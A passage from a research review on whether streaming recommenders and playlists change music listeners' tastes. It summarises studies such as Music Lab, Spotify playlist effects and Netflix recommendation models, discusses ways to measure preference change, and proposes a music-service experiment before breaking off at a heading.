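The lockdown comparison deals best with the problem of choice, because listeners did not decide when the lockdown began. But it covers only two countries, so anything else that changed in South Africa that week could have contributed to the difference in listening. A lockdown also affects people's moods, who they are with and why they play music. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a disrupted routine can change listening, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a recommender.

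The next best approach is to compare people who adopt a service now with people who adopt it later. Hosanagar and colleagues used this approach throughout, and found a similar rise in overlap when they compared people who joined in May with people who joined in July or August. Datta and colleagues compared early adopters of Spotify with late adopters. The number of different artists early adopters listened to rose by about 60 percent in the first two weeks, almost the same as in the main analysis. These checks make it unlikely that the results come from lasting differences between people who want such services and people who don't.

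People may install a recommender just as their interests are changing, and comparing their listening before and after they install it does not rule this out. Suppose a woman decides in March that she wants to explore jazz and installs a recommender to help her. Her collection begins to fill with jazz that week, so the recommender appears to have caused the interest that led her to install it. Another woman who installs it in July for the same reason will show the same pattern four months later. Matching the two women on their earlier listening would not reveal the problem, because their histories may have been identical before they joined.

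Random offers would solve it. Suppose researchers gave a random half of a group of music buyers a free year of streaming, and 40 percent of them took it up, compared with 10 percent of the others. If the half with the offer averaged 33 different artists a week and the other half averaged 30, the effect on those who started streaming because of the offer would be

$$\frac{33-30}{0.40-0.10}=10 \text{ artists a week}.$$

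This calculation assumes that the offer affects listening only by getting people to stream, and that it discourages nobody from streaming. To isolate the recommender, the researchers would have to give everyone the same free catalogue and randomise only whether recommendations appear in it. Otherwise the offer would change both the price of music and the recommendations, as adopting Spotify did.

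## Concentration of listening on popular music

Each listener can play a wider range of music while total listening becomes concentrated on fewer songs, as happened with the four users in the earlier example. Recommenders could cause this because they learn from plays. A song with many plays gives the system more evidence that people like it, so the system may recommend it more often, which can lead to still more plays.

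Listening can become more concentrated without any change in taste. Suppose 1,000 people like two songs equally, and each plays whichever one the service puts first. If the service always puts the same song first, the Gini coefficient of plays across the two songs is 0.5. If it puts each song first half the time, the coefficient is 0.

### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much a song's popularity makes it more popular in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some people, chosen at random, saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else joined one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that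 world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

Downloads were spread more unequally among songs in the worlds where participants could see download counts than in the group where they couldn't. The spread was more unequal still in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds, although random assignment had given the worlds similar mixes of people. The best songs, judged by downloads in the group without counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could rank almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the group without counts, first in one world and 40th in another. A recommender that learned from downloads in the world where "Lockdown" ranked first would have treated it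 as the best song on the site.

Visitors decided whether to listen to each song, and then whether to download it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the two decisions separately in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They found that visitors were more likely to listen to a song if the counts showed it was popular, but that the counts made no material difference to whether they then downloaded it. This is good evidence that the counts concentrated downloads by changing what people heard, not what they liked.

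In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) then misled visitors about which songs were popular. They let real download counts build up, then reversed them in some worlds. The most popular song got the count of the least popular, the second most popular got the count of the second least popular, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

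Most songs gained downloads if the false ranking placed them too high and lost downloads if it placed them too low, so the false ranking partly became the real one. But the very best songs climbed back over time, even from the bottom of the list. Visitors to the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall. If a high rank made people like a song, these visitors should have downloaded the promoted songs as readily as other visitors downloaded the good ones. More likely, they tried the songs at the top and didn't like them enough to download them.

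Music Lab tested people during a single visit, so it could not detect a taste that grows over months of hearing the same hits. It also showed everyone in the same world the same download counts, which makes it a better model of a chart or a popular playlist than of a personalised recommender, which can send different people to different songs.

### What a place on a playlist is worth

Measuring the effect of a playlist on a real service is harder, because editors choose songs they expect to do well, and those songs would probably have had more streams than others anyway. In *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020) address this by examining streams around the days when a song joins or leaves a playlist. They assume that a song's underlying popularity changes gradually, so if its streams jump on the day it joins a playlist with millions of followers, the playlist probably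 caused the jump.

One of their examples is "What Ifs" by Kane Brown, which Spotify added to its Today's Top Hits playlist on 5 October 2017. The playlists that included the song went from a combined 11.6 million followers to 29.2 million, and its daily streams in the United States rose by about 100,000. When Spotify took it off the playlist on 2 November, daily streams fell by about the same amount.

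Aguiar and Waldfogel repeated this comparison for songs on four large playlists, using the daily top 200 songs in 26 countries. They compared streams on the last full day before a song joined or left a playlist with streams on the first full day after. For Today's Top Hits, the average of the gain on joining and the loss on leaving was about 260,000 streams a day worldwide. Songs stayed on the list for about 74 days, so a place on it added about 19.4 million streams. These streams were almost a quarter of the average total for songs on the list and brought in about $77,000 in royalties from Spotify.

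Being on Today's Top Hits gives a song many more plays, but few from each listener. The playlist had 18.5 million followers, so the gain comes to about one extra play per follower every ten weeks. An earlier version of the work, *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018), puts the gain at about a tenth of what it would be if followers listened only to the playlist.

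The estimates could be somewhat too high if other playlists add a song on the same day. Streams were also rising before songs joined Today's Top Hits, so part of the jump may have happened anyway.

Spotify's Global Top 50 allows a cleaner comparison. Spotify compiles the list from streams one or two days earlier, with no editor choosing the songs. The 50th and 51st songs are almost equally popular, but only the 50th gets on the list. Around this point in the ranking, streams usually fall by just under 2 percent from one song to the next, but they fall by 6 percent between the 50th and the 51st. By this estimate, a place on the list adds between 4 and 5 percent to a song's streams, or about 59,000 streams a day.

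Songs get on the list because they are popular, and being on it makes them more popular. Music Lab created the same feedback in an experiment, but here it occurs on a real service. The effect of this one list is modest, since Aguiar and Waldfogel attribute about 3.3 percent of the average listed song's streams to it.

### After a song leaves the list

If hearing a song on a playlist gave people a lasting liking for it, they should keep playing it after it leaves the playlist. The table gives Aguiar and Waldfogel's estimates of the streams a song gains when it joins a playlist and loses when it leaves, for the four playlists that Spotify's editors compile for listeners worldwide. Gains and losses are in daily streams per million of a country's annual streams, and the last column divides the loss by the gain.

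| Playlist | Daily gain on joining | Daily loss on leaving | Loss as a share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits | 3.35 | 2.76 | 82% |
| RapCaviar | 3.05 | 1.37 | 45% |
| ¡Viva Latino! | 3.21 | 1.86 | 58% |
| Baila Reggaeton | 2.15 | 1.39 | 65% |

Songs on Today's Top Hits lost about four-fifths of their initial gain as soon as they left the list. Most of the extra plays therefore depended on the song being on it. The loss was smaller on the other three lists, possibly because more people had saved the songs and kept playing them. But followers may also have begun to skip a song before the editors removed it, so it had fewer extra plays left to lose. Songs stayed on ¡Viva Latino! for an average of more than seven months, long enough for followers to tire of them. The estimates for the smaller lists are also imprecise, especially for Baila Reggaeton.

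The results for new songs are quite different. Each week, Spotify's New Music Friday playlist for each country offers about 50 new songs in an order its editors choose. These songs have no earlier listening to compare with, so Aguiar and Waldfogel compare the same song across countries. If a song is first on the list in the United States and 20th in Canada, and listeners in the two countries have similar taste, any difference in its success is probably due to its rank.

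Songs in first place were more than 80 percentage points more likely to reach a country's top 200 than songs in 50th place. When the researchers compared each song only with itself in other countries, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. The rest of the original gap presumably reflects editors' skill in picking hits. The advantage over 50th place was 18 points for songs in tenth place and 4 points for songs in 20th.

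Editors may also rank a song higher in countries where they expect people to like it more. To allow for this, Aguiar and Waldfogel used differences in foreign songs' ranks that have little to do with the songs' appeal. Countries with large music markets have more domestic songs, which push foreign songs down the list. The resulting estimates were less precise but similar.

Songs stay on New Music Friday for seven days, but their chances of being in the top 200 did not drop sharply on the eighth day. Songs from the top ten places on the playlist still had an advantage after 100 days.

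The contrast between hits and new songs may arise because Today's Top Hits mostly contains songs people already know, while New Music Friday introduces them to new ones. Today's Top Hits mainly saves listeners the trouble of choosing, so its effect largely ends when a song leaves the list. Listeners who discover a song on New Music Friday still know about it a week later. A song that does well in its first week can also get onto a country's Top 50 or into personalised recommendations, which would keep its streams up.

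Some people may also have come to like a new song because they heard it repeatedly that week. National charts cannot separate this from discovery, because they show total streams, not each person's listening.

### Which artists gain

In 2017, music from the United States made up about a quarter of the songs in the charts of 26 countries but 59 percent of the streams. It also filled roughly three-quarters or more of the places on the global playlists that Spotify's editors compiled. It filled only about a third of the places on New Music Friday, where just over half the songs came from independent labels.

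That share does not show whether the editors favoured independent labels, since those labels' songs might have been better. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, therefore look at how songs perform after the editors have ranked them. If independent songs in fifth place get fewer streams than major-label songs in fifth place, the editors ranked the independent songs higher than their later success justified. By this test, New Music Friday favoured independent labels, and there was some evidence that it favoured women. But major labels can spend more on advertising outside Spotify, so their songs might do better from the same rank without being more appealing.

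Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen report in *Platform Power Struggle* that independent labels' share of Spotify's promotion of new music rose from 38 percent at the end of 2017 to 55 percent by early 2020. They say this helps explain a reported fall in the major labels' share of Spotify's royalties over the same period. Spotify shifted listening from major to independent labels by changing what it promoted, so a listener's growing share of independent music may reflect Spotify's playlists more than that listener's taste.

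#### Local music

Another worry is that recommenders spread American music at the expense of music from listeners' own countries. Lesota and colleagues (2022) tested this on listening data from Last.fm and found that one standard algorithm recommended less local music than people played, while another recommended more in most countries. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with data from 30,000 Deezer users, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil.

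Both studies subtract the share of local music in each user's listening from the share in that user's recommendations, then average the differences over users. If 40 percent of a user's plays are local and five of their ten recommendations are local, their score is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. A positive average means the algorithm recommends a larger share of local music than users play, on average.

The first algorithm, NeuMF, is a neural network that learns vectors for users and songs. The second, ItemKNN, recommends songs with an audience similar to that of songs the user has played. On the Last.fm data, Matrosova and colleagues largely reproduced the original study's results. NeuMF recommended less local music than people played in all three countries, and ItemKNN recommended more in Germany and Brazil. On the Deezer data, with the same settings and ten recommendations per user, both algorithms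 favoured local music in every country.

One likely reason is that the users had different tastes. The Last.fm sample had only 254 people from France, and their favourites were mostly older songs in English by acts such as Portishead and Radiohead. The French Deezer users mostly played recent hits, many of them French rap. An algorithm that learns from what its users play will recommend different music to these two groups.

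The results also changed even when the users stayed the same. When the researchers trained NeuMF on the Last.fm data from one country at a time, it favoured local music in Germany, where it had previously done the opposite. In one case, its bias reversed when the list grew from 45 songs to 50. Retraining the same network with different random starting values could also reverse the bias.

The measured bias also depends on how "local" is defined. Deezer's records list both the country an artist comes from and the country where the artist is mainly active. Among French users' plays of songs with a known country, 34 percent were local by the first definition and 50 percent by the second. In Germany, NeuMF was biased towards local music by the first definition and against it by the second. In Brazil, more than half of all plays were of songs without a country label. Still, the bias towards local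 music was strongest in Brazil in almost every version of the test.

These results therefore don't support a general claim that recommenders help or harm local music. The tests also examined only lists of recommendations. Nobody heard the songs, and Deezer wasn't using either algorithm, so the results show what a service might offer but don't measure what anyone came to like.

#### Women and men

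According to Shakespeare and Roth, Epps-Darling and colleagues found in 2020 that male artists had a marginally larger share of the music Spotify users chose for themselves than of the music Spotify recommended. Shakespeare and Roth take this to suggest that listeners' own bias is stronger than the algorithm's.

The recommender did not make the gender imbalance worse than it was in the music people chose for themselves at the time. But if years of recommending mostly male artists had already influenced those choices, the comparison would not detect it.

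Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) simulated that process in *Break the Loop*. They first interviewed musicians, who said that women should get more exposure. They then trained a common type of recommender on two public Last.fm datasets and found that it tended to place the first woman several positions below the first man. To counter this, they moved male artists down each list by a fixed number of places. The simulation assumed that users played what they were recommended. The researchers added those plays to the data, retrained the recommender and repeated the cycle.

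Over the rounds of the simulation, women artists moved up the lists that the recommender produced before any adjustment, because it was now learning from listening histories that contained more of them. A service could in principle correct an imbalance this way and then reduce the correction. The simulation shows how a recommender's output can shift as its recommendations change the data it learns from. But the simulated users had no tastes that could change or lead them to reject a recommendation, and real listeners might skip the songs that had been moved up.

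### Promotion in exchange for lower royalties

A service may also favour some songs because they cost it less. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, labels and artists get extra promotion for a song and accept a lower royalty on the streams that result. Suppose two songs each normally cost the service $4 per thousand plays. If one song's label accepts a 25 percent cut on promoted plays, those plays cost $3 per thousand, and the service earns more by recommending that song even if listeners like both equally.

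*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) models a single streaming service that carries music from two labels and knows what listeners like. Listeners can make the effort to choose songs themselves or let the service choose background music for them. The service gains by filling the background with cheaper music. But if that music differs too much from what listeners want, they choose more of their music themselves. The extra effort makes the service worth less to them, so it cannot charge as much.

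Discovery Mode lowers the royalty on music that was already cheap for the service, so the service can recommend that music more and charge a lower subscription fee. Listeners then spend more effort correcting the mix, which Gambato and Sandrini count as a loss of efficiency. A label can also end up worse off. If its music was already cheaper than its rival's and the service already favoured it, the label may accept a discount only because the rival would otherwise offer one and take its place. The label then earns less on promoted plays and gains no new advantage.

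The model also predicts pressure towards fewer, larger labels, because major labels have an extra reason to expand. When a major label signs artists from smaller competitors, listeners become more sensitive to biased recommendations, and the service has to reduce the bias.

This model is theoretical and has no listening data to test it, but it makes a prediction that could be checked in listening logs. Listeners in the model have fixed tastes. When the service promotes one label's songs, programmed listening includes more of that label's music, and listeners compensate by choosing more of the other label's music themselves. If promotion changed their tastes instead, they should choose more of the promoted label's music. A service could look for this by randomly promoting a label's music to some listeners and not others, though returning to newly discovered songs would also raise that label's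 share of chosen plays.

### Songs made for the ranking

Musicians and labels can respond to a recommender too. If it favours songs that people finish, shorter songs have an advantage, so labels have a reason to release more of them.

*Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) estimates how much this has changed the music on Spotify. It uses a structural model, meaning a model of each party's decisions that is fitted to data and then used to calculate what would happen under different rules. Listeners in the model play a song, skip it or log off. The recommender offers songs that people are likely to finish. A label releases a song if its expected revenue over three years covers the fixed cost of making and promoting it. The listener data come from a sample of 100,000 Spotify sessions from summer 2018.

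Schnidman estimates that a song about 68 seconds longer than average has 17 percent lower odds of being finished. The odds that people play it for at least 30 seconds, the point at which it earns a royalty, are only about 2 percent lower when they choose the song and 3 percent lower when Spotify recommends it. (Schnidman writes in the introduction that listeners are more likely to play longer songs, which doesn't match these figures.) A recommender that rewards completion therefore favours short songs more strongly than listeners do.

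Schnidman then replaces the recommender with one that picks songs at random. Of 749 songs released in the first nine months of 2018 that reached Spotify's Top 200, 248 would no longer have covered their costs. Listeners' welfare would have been about 2 percent lower. Under recommendations based only on popularity, 452 of the songs would have lost money, a few would have become much more profitable, and welfare would have been about 5 percent lower. In the podcast experiment, listening was also less concentrated with personalised lists than with popular ones. Both results suggest that personalisation spreads attention more widely than a chart does.

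The welfare figures partly follow from how Schnidman measures welfare, which rises whenever listeners have more songs to choose from. If a third of the songs disappear, measured welfare has to fall, even if most listeners would hardly miss them.

The main result about length is also smaller than it appears. Removing the songs that would be unprofitable under random recommendations would raise the average length by only about 3 seconds, from about 207 seconds for all 749 songs to 210. Schnidman reports an increase of 8 seconds, but that figure compares the 501 songs that would still be profitable, which average 210 seconds, with the 248 that would not, which average 202.

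The estimates have also moved a great deal between versions. Schnidman (2024) and Schnidman (2025) are earlier versions of the same work.

| Version | Fixed cost of a Top 200 song | Loss of welfare with random recommendations | Reported increase in song length |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $80,000 | 4% | 8 seconds |
| August 2025 | $170,000 | 4% | 33 seconds |
| May 2026 | $1.9 million | about 2% | 8 seconds |

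In all three versions, random recommendations would lead to fewer songs, longer songs and lower welfare. But the estimated cost of a song rose almost 24-fold in under two years, so there is little reason to trust the sizes of these effects. The model also lacks direct data on which songs Spotify considered and rejected. Its estimates of what the recommender favours are based on which songs people finished, and characteristics such as length and tempo explain less than 1 percent of the variation in whether people finished a song.

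The model also leaves out changes to the songs themselves. In it, labels receive finished songs and decide whether to release them. If musicians shorten their introductions or cut a verse to suit the ranking, the full effect could be larger than the model's estimate.

There is some evidence that recommenders affect which songs are released. Schnidman reports that music executives have confirmed releasing different kinds of songs to suit the recommender. Songs on Billboard's Hot 100, the main American singles chart, also became shorter. A simple regression links the arrival of streaming in the United States with a fall of about 12 seconds, and the introduction of Spotify's recommender in 2015 with a further 24. But anything else that changed in those years could have contributed. The royalty rule alone gives musicians a reason to write shorter songs, because each play past 30 seconds counts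 equally and an hour holds twenty three-minute songs but only fifteen four-minute ones.

Schnidman assumes that listeners' tastes stay fixed, and checks whether a growing taste for short songs could explain the trend instead. Between 2017 and 2021, streams on Spotify's charts shifted towards longer songs by about 3 percent in total, the opposite of what a growing taste for short songs would produce. The check is imperfect because streams also depend on what Spotify promotes. But if recommendations favoured short songs, they should have pushed streams towards shorter ones, which makes a strong shift in taste towards short songs even less likely.

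When musicians adapt to a ranking, they change what music is available, so listening can change even if every listener's taste stays the same. Suppose a rock listener loves long guitar solos, and bands stop recording them because people finish those songs less often. The new music she plays will contain fewer solos each year. But she would still choose an old seven-minute track over a new three-minute one if both were equally familiar and easy to play.

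An experiment that gives listeners different recommenders would miss this effect, because musicians write for the whole service and both groups would get the same new songs. Comparing listeners over several years would include the effect but mix it with any change in taste. Older recordings could help separate the two. If the rock listener's choices among songs from before 2010 shift towards shorter ones, new songs cannot be the direct cause, though the way the service presents the old songs still could be.

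## How preference change can be measured

Suppose a service gives two random groups different recommendations for six months, and one group still plays more jazz afterwards. The cause could be the music the service offers them, what they know about jazz, habit, or a change in taste. Every measure of preference change rules out some of these explanations, but measures taken from listening logs usually leave several possible.

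### What listening logs can rule out

Spillover to organic listening, meaning a change in what people play without a recommendation, is the easiest measure to collect. If people who were recommended jazz also play more of it on their own, we can rule out that they chose it only because it was on the screen at that moment. They may still be returning to songs the service recommended earlier, and return visits of this kind probably caused the spillover in Spotify's podcast experiment. Counting only songs that the service never recommended to that person removes return visits, but not the effect of knowledge. A listener who has just discovered Bill Evans may look up his other records even if her taste hasn't changed and she would have loved them ten years ago.

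A washout gives both groups the same treatment after the experiment to test whether a difference between them lasts. If the difference fades, as the podcast effects did, that is evidence against a strong new taste. Even a lasting difference could come from knowledge or habit rather than a change in taste.

Engineers at Microsoft have tried to avoid the washout. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes how they estimate "user learning", a gradual change in how people respond to a treatment, while the experiment is still running. But seasonal changes in listening can produce the same pattern. If one recommender offers more jazz than another, its lead in jazz plays could grow in December because people want jazz Christmas albums.

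Long-term holdout groups, which go without a feature for months or years, are better for detecting slow effects. Most tests are much shorter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, puts the typical length at three days to three months. The experts thought that short and long tests seldom show effects in opposite directions. In 200 Netflix tests, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

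But two months may be too short for taste to change, and the known cases where an effect reversed over time often involve the quality of what people see. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. When Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. These delayed effects resemble what Knight's model predicts for unfamiliar music, though they could also come from people gaining or losing trust in the service.

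A holdout group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, because both groups get older and live through the same events. It doesn't show whether the groups listen differently because their tastes have changed or because they are offered different music throughout. Engineers also keep updating the product, and the algorithm learns from new data, so a gap after two years reflects a series of recommenders. Holdouts are also expensive, because the company has to maintain an old version and withhold improvements from the people who use it.

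Listening on another service removes the influence of the original service's menu, layout and listening records. If recommendations on Spotify gave someone a taste for jazz, she should also play more of it on YouTube Music. But she will still know the music Spotify recommended. The second service's recommender will also soon respond to her jazz plays, so her first few choices on a new account are the most informative.

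### Differences stored in the recommender

A lasting difference in listening may also come from the service's record of each person, which still affects recommendations after both groups move to the same algorithm.

Luo and colleagues' study of a 2022 short-video campaign shows that a small intervention can have a lasting effect on viewing. The platform stopped boosting celebrity clips for each user once one had appeared in their feed, which averages about 400 videos a day. During the campaign, 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. Eight weeks later, the treatment group's late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

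To find out whether the users or the recommender had changed, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of recommended videos played}.$$

Suppose a service recommends ten jazz songs and a listener plays five. If it later recommends twenty and she plays ten, she is responding to jazz as she did before. If it instead recommends ten again and she plays eight, either she likes jazz more or the service has become better at choosing jazz for her.

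In the experiment, the platform recommended more videos from categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Users also played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, but this increase had no clear relation to celebrity content. If the clips had given people a taste for celebrity videos, the increase should have been largest in related categories. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had learned to match people with better videos. They cannot fully rule out that users became more attached to the platform in general, though live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

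Some of the results fit their explanation less well. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6 percent, while games' share rose by 3.9 percent. If the recommender had mainly detected an interest in celebrities, we would expect celebrity videos to gain more. People may also watch different things late at night, in which case more late-night use alone would change the mix. There is strong evidence that a brief intervention can affect viewing for weeks, but weaker evidence about what the recommender learned. The two groups were still seeing different videos after the boost ended, so we can't tell from their later viewing whether their tastes differed.

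Waiting may not be enough to remove the influence of a user's earlier history from their recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts replay real users' viewing of far-right news and then switch to moderate news. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a longer far-right history.

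Thirty songs take only about two hours to play, but the automated accounts switched completely, whereas a listener who still gets some jazz and plays some of it gives the recommender new evidence that she wants jazz. Deleting her history may not be enough either. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), deletion significantly reduced unwanted recommendations for only three of the four topics tested.

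A washout needs either a common ranking, which recommends the same songs to everyone, or a reset, which bases recommendations on each person's listening record from before the experiment. A common ranking gives the cleanest comparison but will suit few people's taste. After a reset, the two groups' records should be similar on average, because the service assigned the groups at random. But the service must keep new plays out of the records during the washout, or a small difference in the groups' listening habits could again produce different recommendations.

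### Choices and ratings under equal conditions

A more direct test offers everyone the same choice. In an incentivised choice from a fixed menu, a listener might hear excerpts from an unfamiliar jazz album and an unfamiliar rock album, then choose one to receive as a gift. The gift gives her a reason to choose what she wants instead of what she thinks the researchers hope for. Because everyone chooses under the same conditions, the menu, the layout of the app and the recommender's record cannot explain a difference between groups. Differences in knowledge could still explain it if people judge the albums partly by what they know of the genre, so longer excerpts are better.

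Blind ratings hide the artist, the genre label and any predicted score. Knowing that jazz exists should not by itself make an unfamiliar recording sound better, so higher blind ratings for jazz would suggest a change in taste. The recordings should be new to every participant, since a higher rating for a song the service has played repeatedly might reflect liking that song alone. The main remaining problem is that people may use the rating scale differently after months in a study. Ratings of other genres help to check this, because someone who has become a more generous rater should score those higher too.

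Attitude scales, which ask people how open they are to a genre or how much they like it, are cheap and easy to repeat. They are also the measure most affected by faulty memory and by people giving the answers they think are expected. The 12-week study of electronic music found only a weak change in openness. Stated interest may also be a poor guide to change. Moscati and colleagues found no substantial difference in the stability of listening between people who said they were more interested in unfamiliar music and those who said they were less interested.

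| Measure | Explanations it can rule out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Organic plays | Jazz being on the screen at that moment | Return visits, knowledge, habit, other recommendations |
| Washout on the same algorithm | The different ranking rules used in the experiment | The recommender's record, knowledge, habit |
| Washout with the same songs offered | Different recommendations, including those from old records | Knowledge, habit |
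| Long-term holdout | Changes that would have happened anyway | Menu, knowledge, habit |
| Another service | The first service's menu, layout and record | Knowledge, habit, the second service's recommendations |
| Incentivised choice | Menu, convenience, the recommender's record | Some knowledge of the genre |
| Blind rating of new songs | Menu, convenience, the recommender's record, names and labels | Expected answers, different use of the scale |
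| Attitude scale | The menu and layout when people answer | Knowledge, expected answers, faulty memory |

### Separating prominence and habit from liking

Without a fixed menu, researchers can use a model to estimate how much prominence adds to a choice. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, did this with 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million Netflix users in the United States. In their model, the value of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

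$$u_{ijt} = A_{it}B_j^{\top} + \sum_r \beta_{jr}\,\mathbb{1}\{j \in C_{irt}\} + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

Here $B_j$ is a list of numbers describing the title's characteristics, and $A_{it}$ is how much the user values each one. The bonus $\beta_{jr}$ applies if the title is among the recommendations $C_{irt}$ in $r$, a prominent part of the screen such as the top 25 places. The last term is random. The model treats $A_{it}B_j^{\top}$ as the user's own preference and the bonus as the effect of the recommendation.

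Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably watch them anyway. To separate the effect of recommendations from users' existing tastes, the researchers relied on differences in recommendations between otherwise similar users, which arise partly because Netflix shows some titles at random to learn about them. They then checked the model with a five-week experiment in eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent and other titles less prominent. The researchers compared what people watched instead of the less prominent titles with the model's predictions, and found a correlation of 0.86.

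In the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. People who are recommended a title watch it more than people who aren't, but 51.3 percent of that gap exists because they were more likely to watch it anyway. A recommendation's effect on an average user accounts for 6.8 percent. The remaining 41.9 percent exists because Netflix chooses people who respond more strongly than average to the recommendation.

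The model is good evidence about prominence, but it cannot show whether recommendations change preferences. It calculates $A_{it}$ from what the user has watched. If a recommendation leads someone to watch a jazz documentary, the model may raise its estimate of her preference for similar titles the next day. The recommendation caused this change, which could reflect knowledge, habit or taste, but the model includes it in her own preference.

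Economists have a related method for separating habit from stable differences between people. Zielnicki and colleagues trace this problem to work by James Heckman in 1981. Suppose half of all listeners choose jazz for 80 percent of their plays and the other half for 20 percent, and that nobody's last play affects the next. Across all listeners, the next play is jazz 68 percent of the time after a jazz play and 32 percent of the time after any other play. This difference arises only because jazz fans account for most of the jazz plays, but it looks like habit.

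The usual solution is a model that gives each person a stable taste and adds a term for having made the same choice last time. In this example the added term would be zero, because a jazz fan chooses jazz 80 percent of the time whatever they chose last time. The method works less well if tastes drift. A listener who slowly comes to love jazz will have long runs of rock early on and long runs of jazz later, and a model with fixed tastes will wrongly attribute these runs to habit.

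Random variation also helps measure preference change. If a service plays an extra jazz song to randomly chosen listeners and they then choose jazz more often than other listeners, the song affected their later choices. Netflix has a further advantage for measuring this, because viewers have to find something new when a film ends, whereas people can replay the same song for years.

### Choosing what to compare with

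People's tastes change as they age, make friends and move house, so researchers can attribute a change to a recommender only by comparing it with what would have happened under a stated alternative. Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal comparison, in which a person could consider all available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Because no such person exists, they use random recommendations as an approximation. Comparing people with their own starting preferences is easier, but it attributes every change to the recommender.

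The answer can reverse depending on which alternative the recommender is compared with. Suppose the rock listener's chance of choosing jazz from an even-handed menu rose from 0.20 in January to 0.35 in July. The table gives invented values for what her July chance would have been under other conditions.

| Compared with | Chance of choosing jazz | Shift credited to the recommender |
|---|---|---|
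| Her own taste in January | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| No recommendations | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Popular songs | 0.22 | +0.13 |
| Random songs | 0.40 | −0.05 |

The Netflix model gives a similar result for concentration. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's current recommender with random recommendations would lower the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of viewing by 2.5 percent, while replacing it with a list of popular titles would raise the index by 42.5 percent. The Gini coefficient would change by less than 1 percent in either case, so the size of the effect depends on the measure used.

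The right comparison depends on the question. An engineer replacing one ranking with another should compare the two rankings. Someone asking whether recommenders change taste at all needs a comparison group that gets no recommendations. Even that group would hear music from charts and friends' playlists that recommenders have influenced, so the comparison would estimate how recommendations affect one listener while everyone else still gets them, not how tastes would develop if recommenders did not exist.

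### An experiment for music

A music service could test for a change in taste by randomly assigning adults who seldom play jazz or folk to five groups and keeping each person in the same group for six months.

| Group | Recommendations for six months |
|---|---|
| Usual | The service's personalised recommender |
| Popular | The most-played songs in the listener's country |
| None | No recommendations, only search, the library and playlists made by users |
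| Jazz | The usual recommender, with jazz in one of every ten recommended places |
| Folk | The usual recommender, with folk in one of every ten recommended places |

The first three groups would show whether the usual recommender shifts taste compared with two realistic alternatives. A group that received random songs would be less useful. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would cut viewing on Netflix by 16 percent, and Netflix had only about 7,000 titles. A music service has tens of millions of songs, so random recommendations would probably drive many people away, and those who stayed would not be typical.

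Comparing the jazz and folk groups is the cleanest test of repeated exposure. Both groups would hear an unfamiliar genre and answer the same questions, so taking part should affect them equally. If hearing jazz builds a taste for it, the jazz group should come to like unfamiliar jazz more than the folk group does, and the reverse should hold for folk.

Six months is much longer than the two-week tests by Ranganathan and colleagues, though it may still miss tastes that take years to develop. A 12-week washout should follow, because late-night viewing in the short-video experiment was still higher after eight weeks. The service would use a common ranking for the first four weeks and a reset for the other eight. It would also remove home-screen shortcuts that built up during the six months.

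#### Keeping the groups separate

The groups could also affect one another through shared training data. If people in the jazz group finish a song, a recommender that learns from everyone may start offering it to the folk group. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this from a large test that boosted new content in some countries. Among the countries without the boost, users engaged more with the boosted content where they had more content in common with users in the boosted countries.

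To keep one group's data from affecting another group's recommendations, researchers can train each group's recommender only on that group's data. But recommenders get worse with less data, and if the groups differ in size, the smaller group's recommender may be affected more. Researchers can also assign whole clusters of similar users to the same recommender, which reduces the influence between groups but leaves fewer independent units to compare. Complete isolation is often infeasible, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025).

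In this experiment, the service could train the shared parts of the recommender on its many users outside the study. Each participant's plays would then affect only that participant's recommendations. The recommender would still learn about new songs, and no group could influence another through the training data.

#### What to measure

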